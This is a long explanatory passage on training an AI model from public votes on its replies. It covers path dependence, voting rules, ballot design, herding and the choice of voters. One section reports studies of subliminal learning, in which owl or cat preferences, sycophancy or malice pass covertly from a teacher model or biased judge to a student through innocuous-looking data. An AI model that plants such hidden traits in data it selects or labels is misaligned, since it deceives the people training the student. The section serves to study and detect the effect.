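Early votes carry extra weight because each winning reply affects the learner's next message, and so what later voters get to decide. This is a form of path dependence. Ten rounds with four candidate replies each allow more than a million different conversations, and the public sees only one.

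Voters compare single replies, not whole conversations, so they might agree almost unanimously in every round and still end up with a learner that most of them would have rejected at the start. A developer can find out how much the result depends on luck in the early rounds by running several copies of the conversation in parallel, each with its own votes.

Changing the weights after every round adds another kind of path dependence. Suppose the developer uses the cautious setting β = 1 but makes the newly trained learner the reference model each time. If voters choose between frank and warm replies in ten rounds and favor the same kind 60 to 40 each time, the odds of the learner giving that kind of reply multiply by 1.5 in every round. After ten rounds they are 58 to 1, the same as after one round of training with β = 0.1. Keeping the original model as the reference prevents this build-up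 but limits how far the learner can develop. As a compromise, the developer can collect many rounds of votes with the weights fixed and then train on them together, so that an accident in one round can affect the next only through the text of the conversation.

### What voters can't see in a reply

A learner that trains on a winning reply can pick up more than voters see in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from data that do not visibly express them. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

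Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher and 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest kind of adapter. The adapter that is easiest to remove therefore also passed on the hidden preference most strongly. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

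The original finding was that teacher and student must come from the same base model, and later work partly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, though it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

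*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions, mostly in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did. When the two differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did. Among the students that passed this test, the typical gain fell from 35 percentage points to less than one. Using different base models therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

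Preference pairs can also carry hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model helped select 25,000 pairs from an existing dataset of 740,000 to encourage sycophancy or malice. DPO on those pairs strengthened the trait, and such effects also appeared in student models unlike the one that made the selection. The researchers could also recover descriptions of the trait from the data, which might help developers check a dataset before using it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues found that a biased model judge could pass on a trait through its preference labels alone.

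In these two studies a model chose the pairs or the labels. Members of the public are unlikely to vote according to a hidden pattern, but if a developer lets a model shortlist the candidate replies or fill in missing votes, that model could introduce one. Feng and colleagues also found that a hidden preference in selected pairs hardly transferred at β = 0.02 and became stronger when they raised β from 0.04 to 0.16. If the trend continues, a value of β that protects a minority of voters could also help a hidden trait spread.

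A public vote is therefore no safeguard against this kind of influence. A thousand people can read four replies about a short story and learn nothing about the other traits of the models that wrote them. Feng and colleagues note that some datasets of this kind contain faint clues that careful readers can often find, but a voter who sees one ballot is not looking for a pattern across thousands. The experiments all involved training, so they are not evidence that the same effect occurs when the winning reply only enters the learner's context. Most used at least 10,000 examples, far more than one conversation would supply. Tang and colleagues needed only a few hundred texts when the student could learn from the teacher's full word probabilities, which a public vote does not pass on. A developer who pools many conversations for training should choose proposers from other model families and test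 the learner for traits that nobody voted on.

### Voting on replies or on principles

The public can also vote on written principles, which a model then applies to replies that no voter has seen. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

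Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, instead of simply keeping the most popular statements. Suppose one group has 650 members and the other has 350. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one has 72.5% support overall but scores only 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

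The researchers took statements from the top of this ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing principles. They merged duplicates and reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model used these instructions to choose between possible replies, which people would otherwise have done.

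The researchers then compared the public version with a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two were about equal in mathematics, language tests and helpfulness. Raters gave Anthropic's version a slight edge on harmlessness, while the public version had lower bias scores in all nine social categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence and Anthropic's version declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

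*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues for voting on goals before replies, because a vote on a reply depends on both the outcome the voter wants and what they predict the reply will do. In the short-story case, a supporter of the warm reply may value honesty as much as anyone but expect criticism to make the user give up writing. The vote would then seem to show a disagreement about values when the voters disagree only about consequences.

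Konya and colleagues asked roughly 600 members of the US public which outcomes and values should guide a model's answers on mental health, and seven experts wrote rules to achieve them. Support for the three sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%. On 65 sample answers, scores based on the rules correlated closely with the experts' own judgements (0.84).

People can agree on objectives because objectives don't settle the hard cases. Supporters of the frank reply and supporters of the warm one could all vote for "be honest" and "be kind" and still disagree about what to tell the user. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Voting on replies makes people choose but doesn't record their reasons.

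For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used people's rankings of replies to propose changes to its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each one and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to draft the proposed changes.

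OpenAI's internal reviewers then made the decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also collected reasons in a more usable form, by asking participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and letting them add their own. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In a later test on new replies, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore predict preferences better than chance, but not well enough to replace a vote, partly because people often disagree. A shortened version keeps up to four compatible criteria per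 prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Writing and weighing principles takes people longer than picking a reply, and AI representatives might do some of that work. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that debate AI policy on behalf of individuals. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, though they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. In separate experiments, agents told to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence on the result.

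A developer could use both kinds of vote. The developer could first rule out candidate replies that conflict with broadly supported principles, then let voters choose among the rest. If each voter also marked the principle that mattered most to them, the developer would learn whether the 290 people who chose the warm reply wanted less honesty or only kinder wording.

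## Drawing up the ballot and counting the votes

Whether people vote on replies or on principles, somebody has to decide what goes on the ballot and how to count the votes. Either decision can change the winner even if no voter changes their mind.

### Choosing the candidate replies

With two replies on the ballot, the one with more votes wins, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. But whoever picked the two replies has already made most of the decision. Each further reply gives voters more choice but also more to read, and lets a reply win with a smaller share of the vote. If voters rank the replies, each ballot also provides more information, since a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that asking people for the best of three replies can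 in principle reveal how preferences vary across a population, which one pairwise choice per person cannot. This depends on assumptions about how people choose, but it is a reason to offer at least three. Few people will read ten replies carefully, so three to five seems a sensible range.

The replies also need to differ. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles, so four replies from one model might all give the frank advice in different words. Using proposers from different model families helps. The developer could also give each proposer a brief, such as arguing for frankness or for kindness, but the briefs would then determine which positions voters can choose between. Leaving one or two places for proposers without a brief would limit that influence.

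Somebody must also remove replies that are harmful, off topic or nearly identical to others. Whoever does this has a good deal of power, as the worked ballot below shows. The developer should publish the grounds for removal in advance and the removed replies afterwards, and should not remove a reply just because it seems unlikely to win.

### What voters see

A voter who sees that a reply comes from a famous company's model may vote for the company rather than the reply. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Arena hides the names until people have voted and filters out answers in which a model gives its own name, but that they could often still identify the model from its writing. Once a round closes, the developer can publish the names so that anyone can check whether one proposer keeps winning.

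Showing the replies in a different random order to each voter spreads any advantage of the top position evenly. With four replies and 1,000 voters, each reply comes first for about 250 people. Voters who click on the first reply without reading still add noise, but the developer can measure how much by recording the order each voter saw. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings. Sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results, because small early differences grew.

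Voters also need a way to reject every reply. Adding "none of these" to a list from which each person picks one works badly, because it could win with 300 votes out of 1,000 even if the other 700 people had all found a reply they liked. The developer could instead ask voters to pick a favourite and separately mark which replies are acceptable. If fewer than half accept the winner, the proposers write new replies. Without a limit, a determined group could stall the conversation, so the developer should announce what happens after a second rejection. The learner might, for example, continue without advice.

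### Running totals and the first upvote

Showing the count while people vote makes voting livelier, but it also affects how they vote. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this in a randomised experiment published in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, they took 101,281 new comments on a news-discussion site and gave some a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone.

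MIT News reported that a single false upvote made the next viewer of a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. Nobody corrected the false upvotes. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category.

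A false upvote could have brought a comment more votes by drawing in people who would have liked it anyway. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the false votes brought in more voters, but that the team found little evidence that they attracted a different type of person. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. According to the forum post *Meta*, the site did not sort comments by popularity, so the extra votes did not come from comments being placed higher on the page.

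Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014, with partly different results. A false upvote raised the final score of a post by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A false downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so later voters did not generally correct it. Because Reddit ranks posts and comments by score, a false vote also changed how many people saw them. The size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the site, but in both experiments one early vote changed the later ones.

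In both, people rated items one at a time, whereas voters in a round choose between replies, and nobody knows how strong herding would be in that setting. When two replies are almost tied, even a much weaker effect could decide the winner, and the conversation then moves on before anyone can correct the result. Hiding the totals until the round closes avoids most of the problem and has little downside, since the developer can publish the full count afterwards. It also makes tactical voting harder. People may still tell one another how they voted, especially in a livestream chat.

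### One ballot, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank three replies to the short-story question, where A is frank, B is questioning and C is warm.

| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 22 |
| A, C, B | 15 |
| B, A, C | 12 |
| B, C, A | 15 |
| C, A, B | 3 |
| C, B, A | 33 |

Under plurality, the rule in the original short-story vote, each person votes for one reply and the reply with the most votes wins. Approval voting lets people vote for as many replies as they find acceptable. A Borda count gives a reply one point for every reply that a voter ranks below it, so on this three-reply ballot a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. A Condorcet method compares the replies two at a time and elects any reply that beats each of the others.

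| Count | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality votes | 37 | 27 | 36 | A |
| Borda points | 89 | 109 | 102 | B |
| Head-to-head wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by the same margin. B beats A by 60 to 40.

Approval voting could elect any of the three. If everyone approves only their favourite, the result is the same as under plurality and A wins. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with 82 approvals, against 66 for C and 52 for A. If C's supporters approve only C while everyone else approves two, C wins with 66 and the others get 49 each. The result therefore depends on how many replies people approve as well as on which ones they prefer.

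A has the weakest claim to win, since 48 of the 100 voters rank it last and it loses to both of the other replies. The choice between B and C is harder. C beats B by only two votes, while B beats A by a much wider margin than C does, and only 18 people rank B last. Those who want the reply a majority prefers will choose C, and those who want one that few people dislike will choose B. Either way, plurality is a poor rule when several replies compete, although it is the easiest to explain.

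The same ballot shows that someone who controls the filter and knows the voters' preferences can make any of the three replies win without changing a vote. With all three replies, A wins under plurality. If the developer removes C, its supporters' votes go to their next choices and B beats A by 60 to 40. If the developer removes B instead, C beats A by 51 to 49.

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Twelve voters prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z and 15 prefer Z to X, so each option loses to one of the others. A Borda count elects Z. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each voter's next choice, elects X. Ranked pairs, the Tideman method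 that OpenAssistant adapted, drops the weakest majority, X's win over Y by 12 to 11, and elects Y.

### What a copy does to the count

A clone is a candidate nearly identical to another on the same ballot. Suppose a second proposer also writes a frank reply, A2, and A's 37 supporters split, with 19 choosing A and 18 choosing A2. C then wins the plurality count with 36 votes, even though frankness is as popular as before. C would win even if only two of A's supporters switched to A2, because A would be left with 35 votes.

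Under a Borda count, a copy can have the opposite effect. If every voter ranks A2 immediately below A, A gains a point from each voter and wins with 189 points, against 169 for B, 153 for C and 89 for A2. This works only if the copy is slightly worse than the original. If half the voters preferred A2 to A, the two would get 139 points each and B would still win. The proposers of B and C could add copies too, and the advantage would then go to whoever entered the most. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding copies of models can also change the rankings on a leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry scores.

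C is still the Condorcet winner after the copy is added, because C also beats A2 by 51 to 49. The copy doesn't change the result under approval voting either, provided that people who approve of A also approve of A2.

It can be hard to judge before the vote whether two replies are clones. "Name the weak ending" and "name the weak ending gently" might count as one reply or two. Conitzer and colleagues give a strict definition based only on the rankings, in which two replies are clones if every voter ranks both above or both below each other reply. A developer who collects full rankings can therefore look for near-clones afterwards and check whether merging them would have changed the winner.

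For training, Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry method that weights each reply by how much of the range of possible replies it represents. Two nearly identical replies then split the weight that either would have had alone. The method requires a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, so someone still has to decide when two replies give the same advice.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores amount to a Borda count

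A developer who trains a reward model on the votes has already chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when people disagree, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by Borda count.

The proof follows from how a computer fits the scores. Raising a reply's score reduces the penalty for comparisons it won and increases the penalty for those it lost. At the best fit, these effects balance for every reply, which happens when the share of wins the formula predicts for the reply, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so the reply with the highest average share of wins gets the highest score. That average share is the reply's Borda count divided by the most points it could have received.

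In the worked ballot, A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and 49% of those with C, an average of 44.5%, or 89 points out of a possible 200. B averages 54.5% and C 51%. The fitted scores are about −0.15 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.03 for C. From these scores, the formula predicts that 52% of people prefer B to C, although only 49% do. No set of scores could match the results of all three contests, and the scores that fit best put B first.

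The result assumes that voters compare all pairs equally often and that each reply can have any score. Pairs that come up more often count for more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise this concern in *Distortion of AI Alignment* about Chatbot Arena, which showed new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a Borda count tends to favour compromises over replies that people either love or hate, and that critics think this rewards blandness. The questioning reply wins the worked ballot even though it has the fewest first-place votes. Evorus's stock phrases similarly did well because they were hard to object to.

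A Borda count also doesn't measure how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' votes would make the chatbot mention the grants less often, which would greatly harm the minority to spare the majority a minor inconvenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the option with the highest average benefit.

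### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only rule for combining rankings that meets three desirable conditions is one that copies a single person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants. First, the rule must accept any set of individual rankings and produce a complete collective ranking without cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Second, if everyone prefers one reply to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Third, the collective order of two replies must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

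In practice, most voting rules give up independence. In the worked ballot, plurality puts A ahead of C, but C beats A if B drops out, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and C. A rule can violate independence often or only in unusual cases, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use ratings instead of rankings or that choose by lottery.

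In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem. If at least three replies can win, and the rule involves no chance and no dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality, the 15 people who rank the replies B, C, A can see that B is losing. If two of them vote for C instead, C beats A by 38 to 37, and they avoid the reply they like least.

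Under a Borda count, the 33 people who rank the replies C, B, A could try to help C by putting B last. If 8 to 12 of them do so, C wins. If 14 or more do so, the extra points make A, their last choice, the winner. They would need to know the other votes quite precisely to succeed, which is another reason to hide running totals.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise or how easy they are to spot, and it doesn't apply to some voting methods. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a reply out of ten. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the final rating is the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead. The median, which is the middle of the three ratings, is 6 either way. Medians suit questions with a single scale, such as how blunt the learner should be, but not a choice between different kinds of advice.

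### Better rules for training

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule openly instead of accepting whichever one is built into the training method. In one of their proposals, several people rank the replies to each prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the model is trained on the collective ranking. A public vote already supplies the rankings, so a developer could adopt this with little extra work. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that allow several winners. A learner could then read both the frank and the warm reply, with a note that voters were divided.

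In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested training methods against two basic requirements. First, if every voter prefers one reply to another, the reward model should score the preferred reply higher. Second, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it should. They studied reward models that describe each reply by a fixed list of features and give each feature a weight. For these models, the Bradley–Terry method and many similar ones can fail both requirements.

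The failure occurs because the same weights have to fit every comparison. Adjusting them to fit many other pairs better can reverse the order of two replies that everyone ranks the same way. Giving each reply its own score would prevent this, but the model then couldn't score replies that nobody had voted on.

Using only the majority's choice in each pair fixes the second failure but not the first. Ge and colleagues proved this for every rule of this kind and designed a more complicated rule that meets both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates these requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry method on artificial and real preferences. The proofs show only that the failures can happen, and unanimous votes are rare anyway. The second requirement matters more for a public vote, because a majority will often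 prefer one reply to each of the others.

Gölz and colleagues ask how far a voting rule can fall short of the best possible result for voters. They assume that each voter gives every reply a value between 0 and 1 and, when choosing between two replies, is more likely to pick the one they value more. A number k measures how reliable these choices are. At k = 5, a voter who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average value to the average value the rule achieves.

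Vote totals can hide which reply has the highest average value. Suppose that 20 of 100 voters value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80 value that reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The average value is 0.20 for the minority's favourite and 0.08 for every other reply. Yet with k = 5, every head-to-head contest comes out at almost exactly 50 to 50. The minority's preference is much stronger, but the majority's larger numbers offset it in the totals.

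If each voter makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 when k = 5. Maximal lotteries, described below, achieve this limit. A Borda count is worse, but its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4.

The gap widens when training must also keep the model close to a reference model, as most methods require. The worst case for InstructGPT's method and for DPO then grows exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the same guarantee as before. It trains the model so that its replies would win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other model that stays equally close to the reference. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much an ordinary public vote would lose.

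Collecting more than one comparison from each voter also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that with two comparisons per person, a developer can under some conditions work out which types of voter exist and how common each is. The developer could then tell an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one, even though both produce a 50 to 50 split. The developer should therefore store each person's choices together instead of breaking them up into anonymous pairs.

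Developers can also use the votes to train a reward model to estimate how much people disagree about a reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. Their data mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer could use such ranges to find replies that divide the public before training the learner on them.

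### Choosing by lottery

The developer can draw the winner at random instead of always choosing the most popular reply. In the simplest lottery, each reply's chance of winning equals its share of first choices, so in the worked ballot A would have a 37% chance, C 36% and B 27%. Voters have no reason to lie, because a vote raises only the chance of the reply it names and so helps them most when they name their favorite. A group with 40% of the votes would win about four rounds in ten instead of losing every time. However, A would still be the most likely winner, even though nearly half the voters rank it last.

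A maximal lottery sets each reply's chance of winning so that the reply it picks gets, on average, at least half the votes against any other reply or lottery. If one reply beats all the others, it is certain to win. C would win the worked ballot every time, so the 49 people who prefer A to C would gain nothing from the lottery. The lottery spreads the chances across several replies only when the majorities form a cycle. In the 23-voter example, Y would win with a probability of 7/11, X with 3/11 and Z with 1/11. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-clones can.

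Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* proposes using vodle, a voting tool designed for consensus. Everyone rates every reply to a prompt, vodle turns the ratings into a probability for each reply, and a model learns these probabilities from many prompts. The learner would then train on a mixture of replies instead of a single winner, which would avoid much of the amplification that turns a 60 to 40 split into odds of 58 to 1. The proposal is only an outline and includes no test results.

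In a single developmental conversation, all later discussion builds on each lottery draw, and voters may find it hard to accept that a reply with 12% support won by luck. Lotteries make more sense when the developer runs several copies of the conversation or trains on thousands of rounds, because the outcomes then tend to match the vote shares more closely.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

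Bridging rules favour replies that people like even though they usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that correct or explain posts and rate one another's notes. Its basic model predicts each rating with the formula

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

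A computer estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label people as left or right. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its high ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. A note appears under the post only when its helpfulness score is high enough, which usually requires good ratings from both sides. A developer could apply a simpler bridging rule to replies by multiplying the approval rates of different groups, as Huang, Liao and colleagues did for principles.

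A bridging rule prevents one large group from winning every round, but it may favour vague replies even more than a Borda count does, and it can block a correct reply that one side dislikes. The Community Notes version accounts only for the main division among the voters, so a small minority that doesn't fit it may gain nothing. This version also needs many ratings from the same people to estimate their viewpoints. If most people vote only a few times, as many viewers of the Twitch robots did, it won't be reliable, though a developer could ask voters about their views instead.

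### The Habermas Machine

In the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, people vote on statements that a language model writes on their behalf. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a political or social question. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), one model then writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method, a Condorcet method, combines the predicted rankings.

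The members see only the statements that do best in this simulated election. They rank these statements, then criticize the winner. The model uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again. A round takes about 15 minutes.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the machine's statement in 56% of cases, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Disagreement within the groups fell after machine-mediated discussions, but not after unmediated ones. A citizens' assembly chosen to match the country's population gave similar results. The machine's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' statements did,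 but did not include the minority's position significantly more or less.

The simulated election is the most useful part for a public vote on replies. Proposers could write 32 replies, and the developer could use predicted votes to narrow them to four. Since voters would never see a reply that the reward model had underrated, the developer should sometimes put a randomly chosen reply on the ballot to see how it does. If voters reject every reply, the proposers could also use the round of criticism to learn what to change.

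However, a good group statement is not necessarily good advice, because people can agree on a statement or on principles without settling the hard cases. Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

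## Deciding who votes and correcting for who turns up

Every counting rule starts from a fixed set of voters. In the worked ballot, 37 of 100 people ranked the frank reply first, but a hundred published novelists might have ranked the replies quite differently. A developer therefore has to decide whose views the vote should represent, then find out how the actual voters differ from that group.

### Five possible publics

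Dai (2026) ran a small conference at Berkeley on public feedback for AI and later wrote in *Who is the public?* that the choice of public affects which concerns seem important and how to understand people's views. The public could be an AI model's users, anyone who turns up, a recruited sample, a panel drawn by lot or the people the model affects.

Users know the model, and much of its effect on the world comes through them. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for this reason, but calls ChatGPT's users "a very particular choice" of public. Emma Pierson, a speaker at the conference, showed polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A vote among users could therefore get even the direction of public opinion wrong.

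A vote open to anyone is cheap to run, and nobody has to decide who is eligible. Arena argues that good evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience" as well as expert opinion. But an open vote represents only people with the time and interest to take part.

Developers who recruit a sample can match it to the population and ask everyone the same questions. They lose some realism, because people answer researchers' questions instead of pursuing their own purposes. Pay may also affect who takes part. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to 10 dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and people at the conference were unsure how this affected the results. She would trust polls for rough judgements of the public mood but not for precise figures.

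Choosing a panel by lot is called sortition. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use it to pick a small group that resembles the population, then give its members time to learn and discuss. A panel could read all thirty-nine earlier rounds before voting on the fortieth. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that focusing on deliberation and sortition is not enough to understand a healthy democracy, and that lasting publics and their influence on collective behaviour matter more. For instance, a panel that disbands after its last vote can't object if the developer ignores its votes.

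The case for asking the people affected goes back to the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1927 defined a public as those who feel the indirect consequences of what others do. *Experimental Publics* draws on his debate with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary people could direct public affairs, to examine events where members of the public test AI systems for flaws. By Dewey's standard, people who show their writing to the learner should have a say in how frank it is. People who never use it, such as the neighbours of a new data centre, might also deserve a say. These groups have the most at stake, but nobody keeps a list of them, and a learner that is still changing may affect people its developer didn't expect.

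### Who turns up when anyone can vote

Little is known about Arena's voters. Its public log of about 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The log records the language of each prompt, but not the voter's age, education or occupation.

*Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, gives some idea of where voters live. Its 11,650 users came from 136 countries, with 18.7% in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, 5.9% in Germany and 5.5% in China. India, the world's most populous country, was not among the top four. In January 2026 LMArena reported users in 150 countries, though a site with users in many countries can still attract mainly one kind of person.

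Even on these sites, most exchanges end without a vote. Arena's 82 million votes came from more than 700 million conversations, about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The French data in *What Wins a Vote?* contain roughly 208,000 reactions across 641,277 conversation turns. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* points out that voters select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by voting.

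*compar:IA* reports that the French site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. Their preferences may not match those of people with fewer digital skills. Visitors may also come to test the models rather than to get something done, which leads to shorter and simpler prompts.

A rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, collects votes from people who already do paid work for the data company Scale AI, which can verify their country, age, language, education and profession. Voting is unpaid, but contributors get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 of these comparisons and found that people's professions strongly influenced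 which models they preferred. Scale Labs reports that software engineers and non-experts preferred different model families on coding tasks. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that its voters' backgrounds matter, and Arena's public records can't be used to settle the question because they lack that information.

### PRISM: the same models, judged by different people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how the choice of voters changes the result. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The participants first described their backgrounds, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something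 controversial in their community.

In each conversation, four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two replies at each later turn. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

This resembles a developmental conversation, except that one person makes all the choices and the first winner writes all the later candidates. Kirk and colleagues found that replies at later turns were more alike and their scores closer together. A developer who wants voters to have a real choice should therefore invite several proposers to every round.

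The researchers matched their UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. They then compared how different groups ranked the models. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

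Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the rankings varied widely even between random groups of 100 people. The topic also affected the rankings. The model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. However, even people who asked nearly identical questions disagreed about which answers were good. One such question, whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

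Kirk and colleagues also tested what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, used each group's average ratings to pick a model, and measured how much the population liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices than mixed groups for the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off, which the overall average alone would not have shown.

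People still disagreed, whichever group of voters was chosen. In the US sample, people picked even the most popular model as their first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. PRISM's participants were also mostly white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

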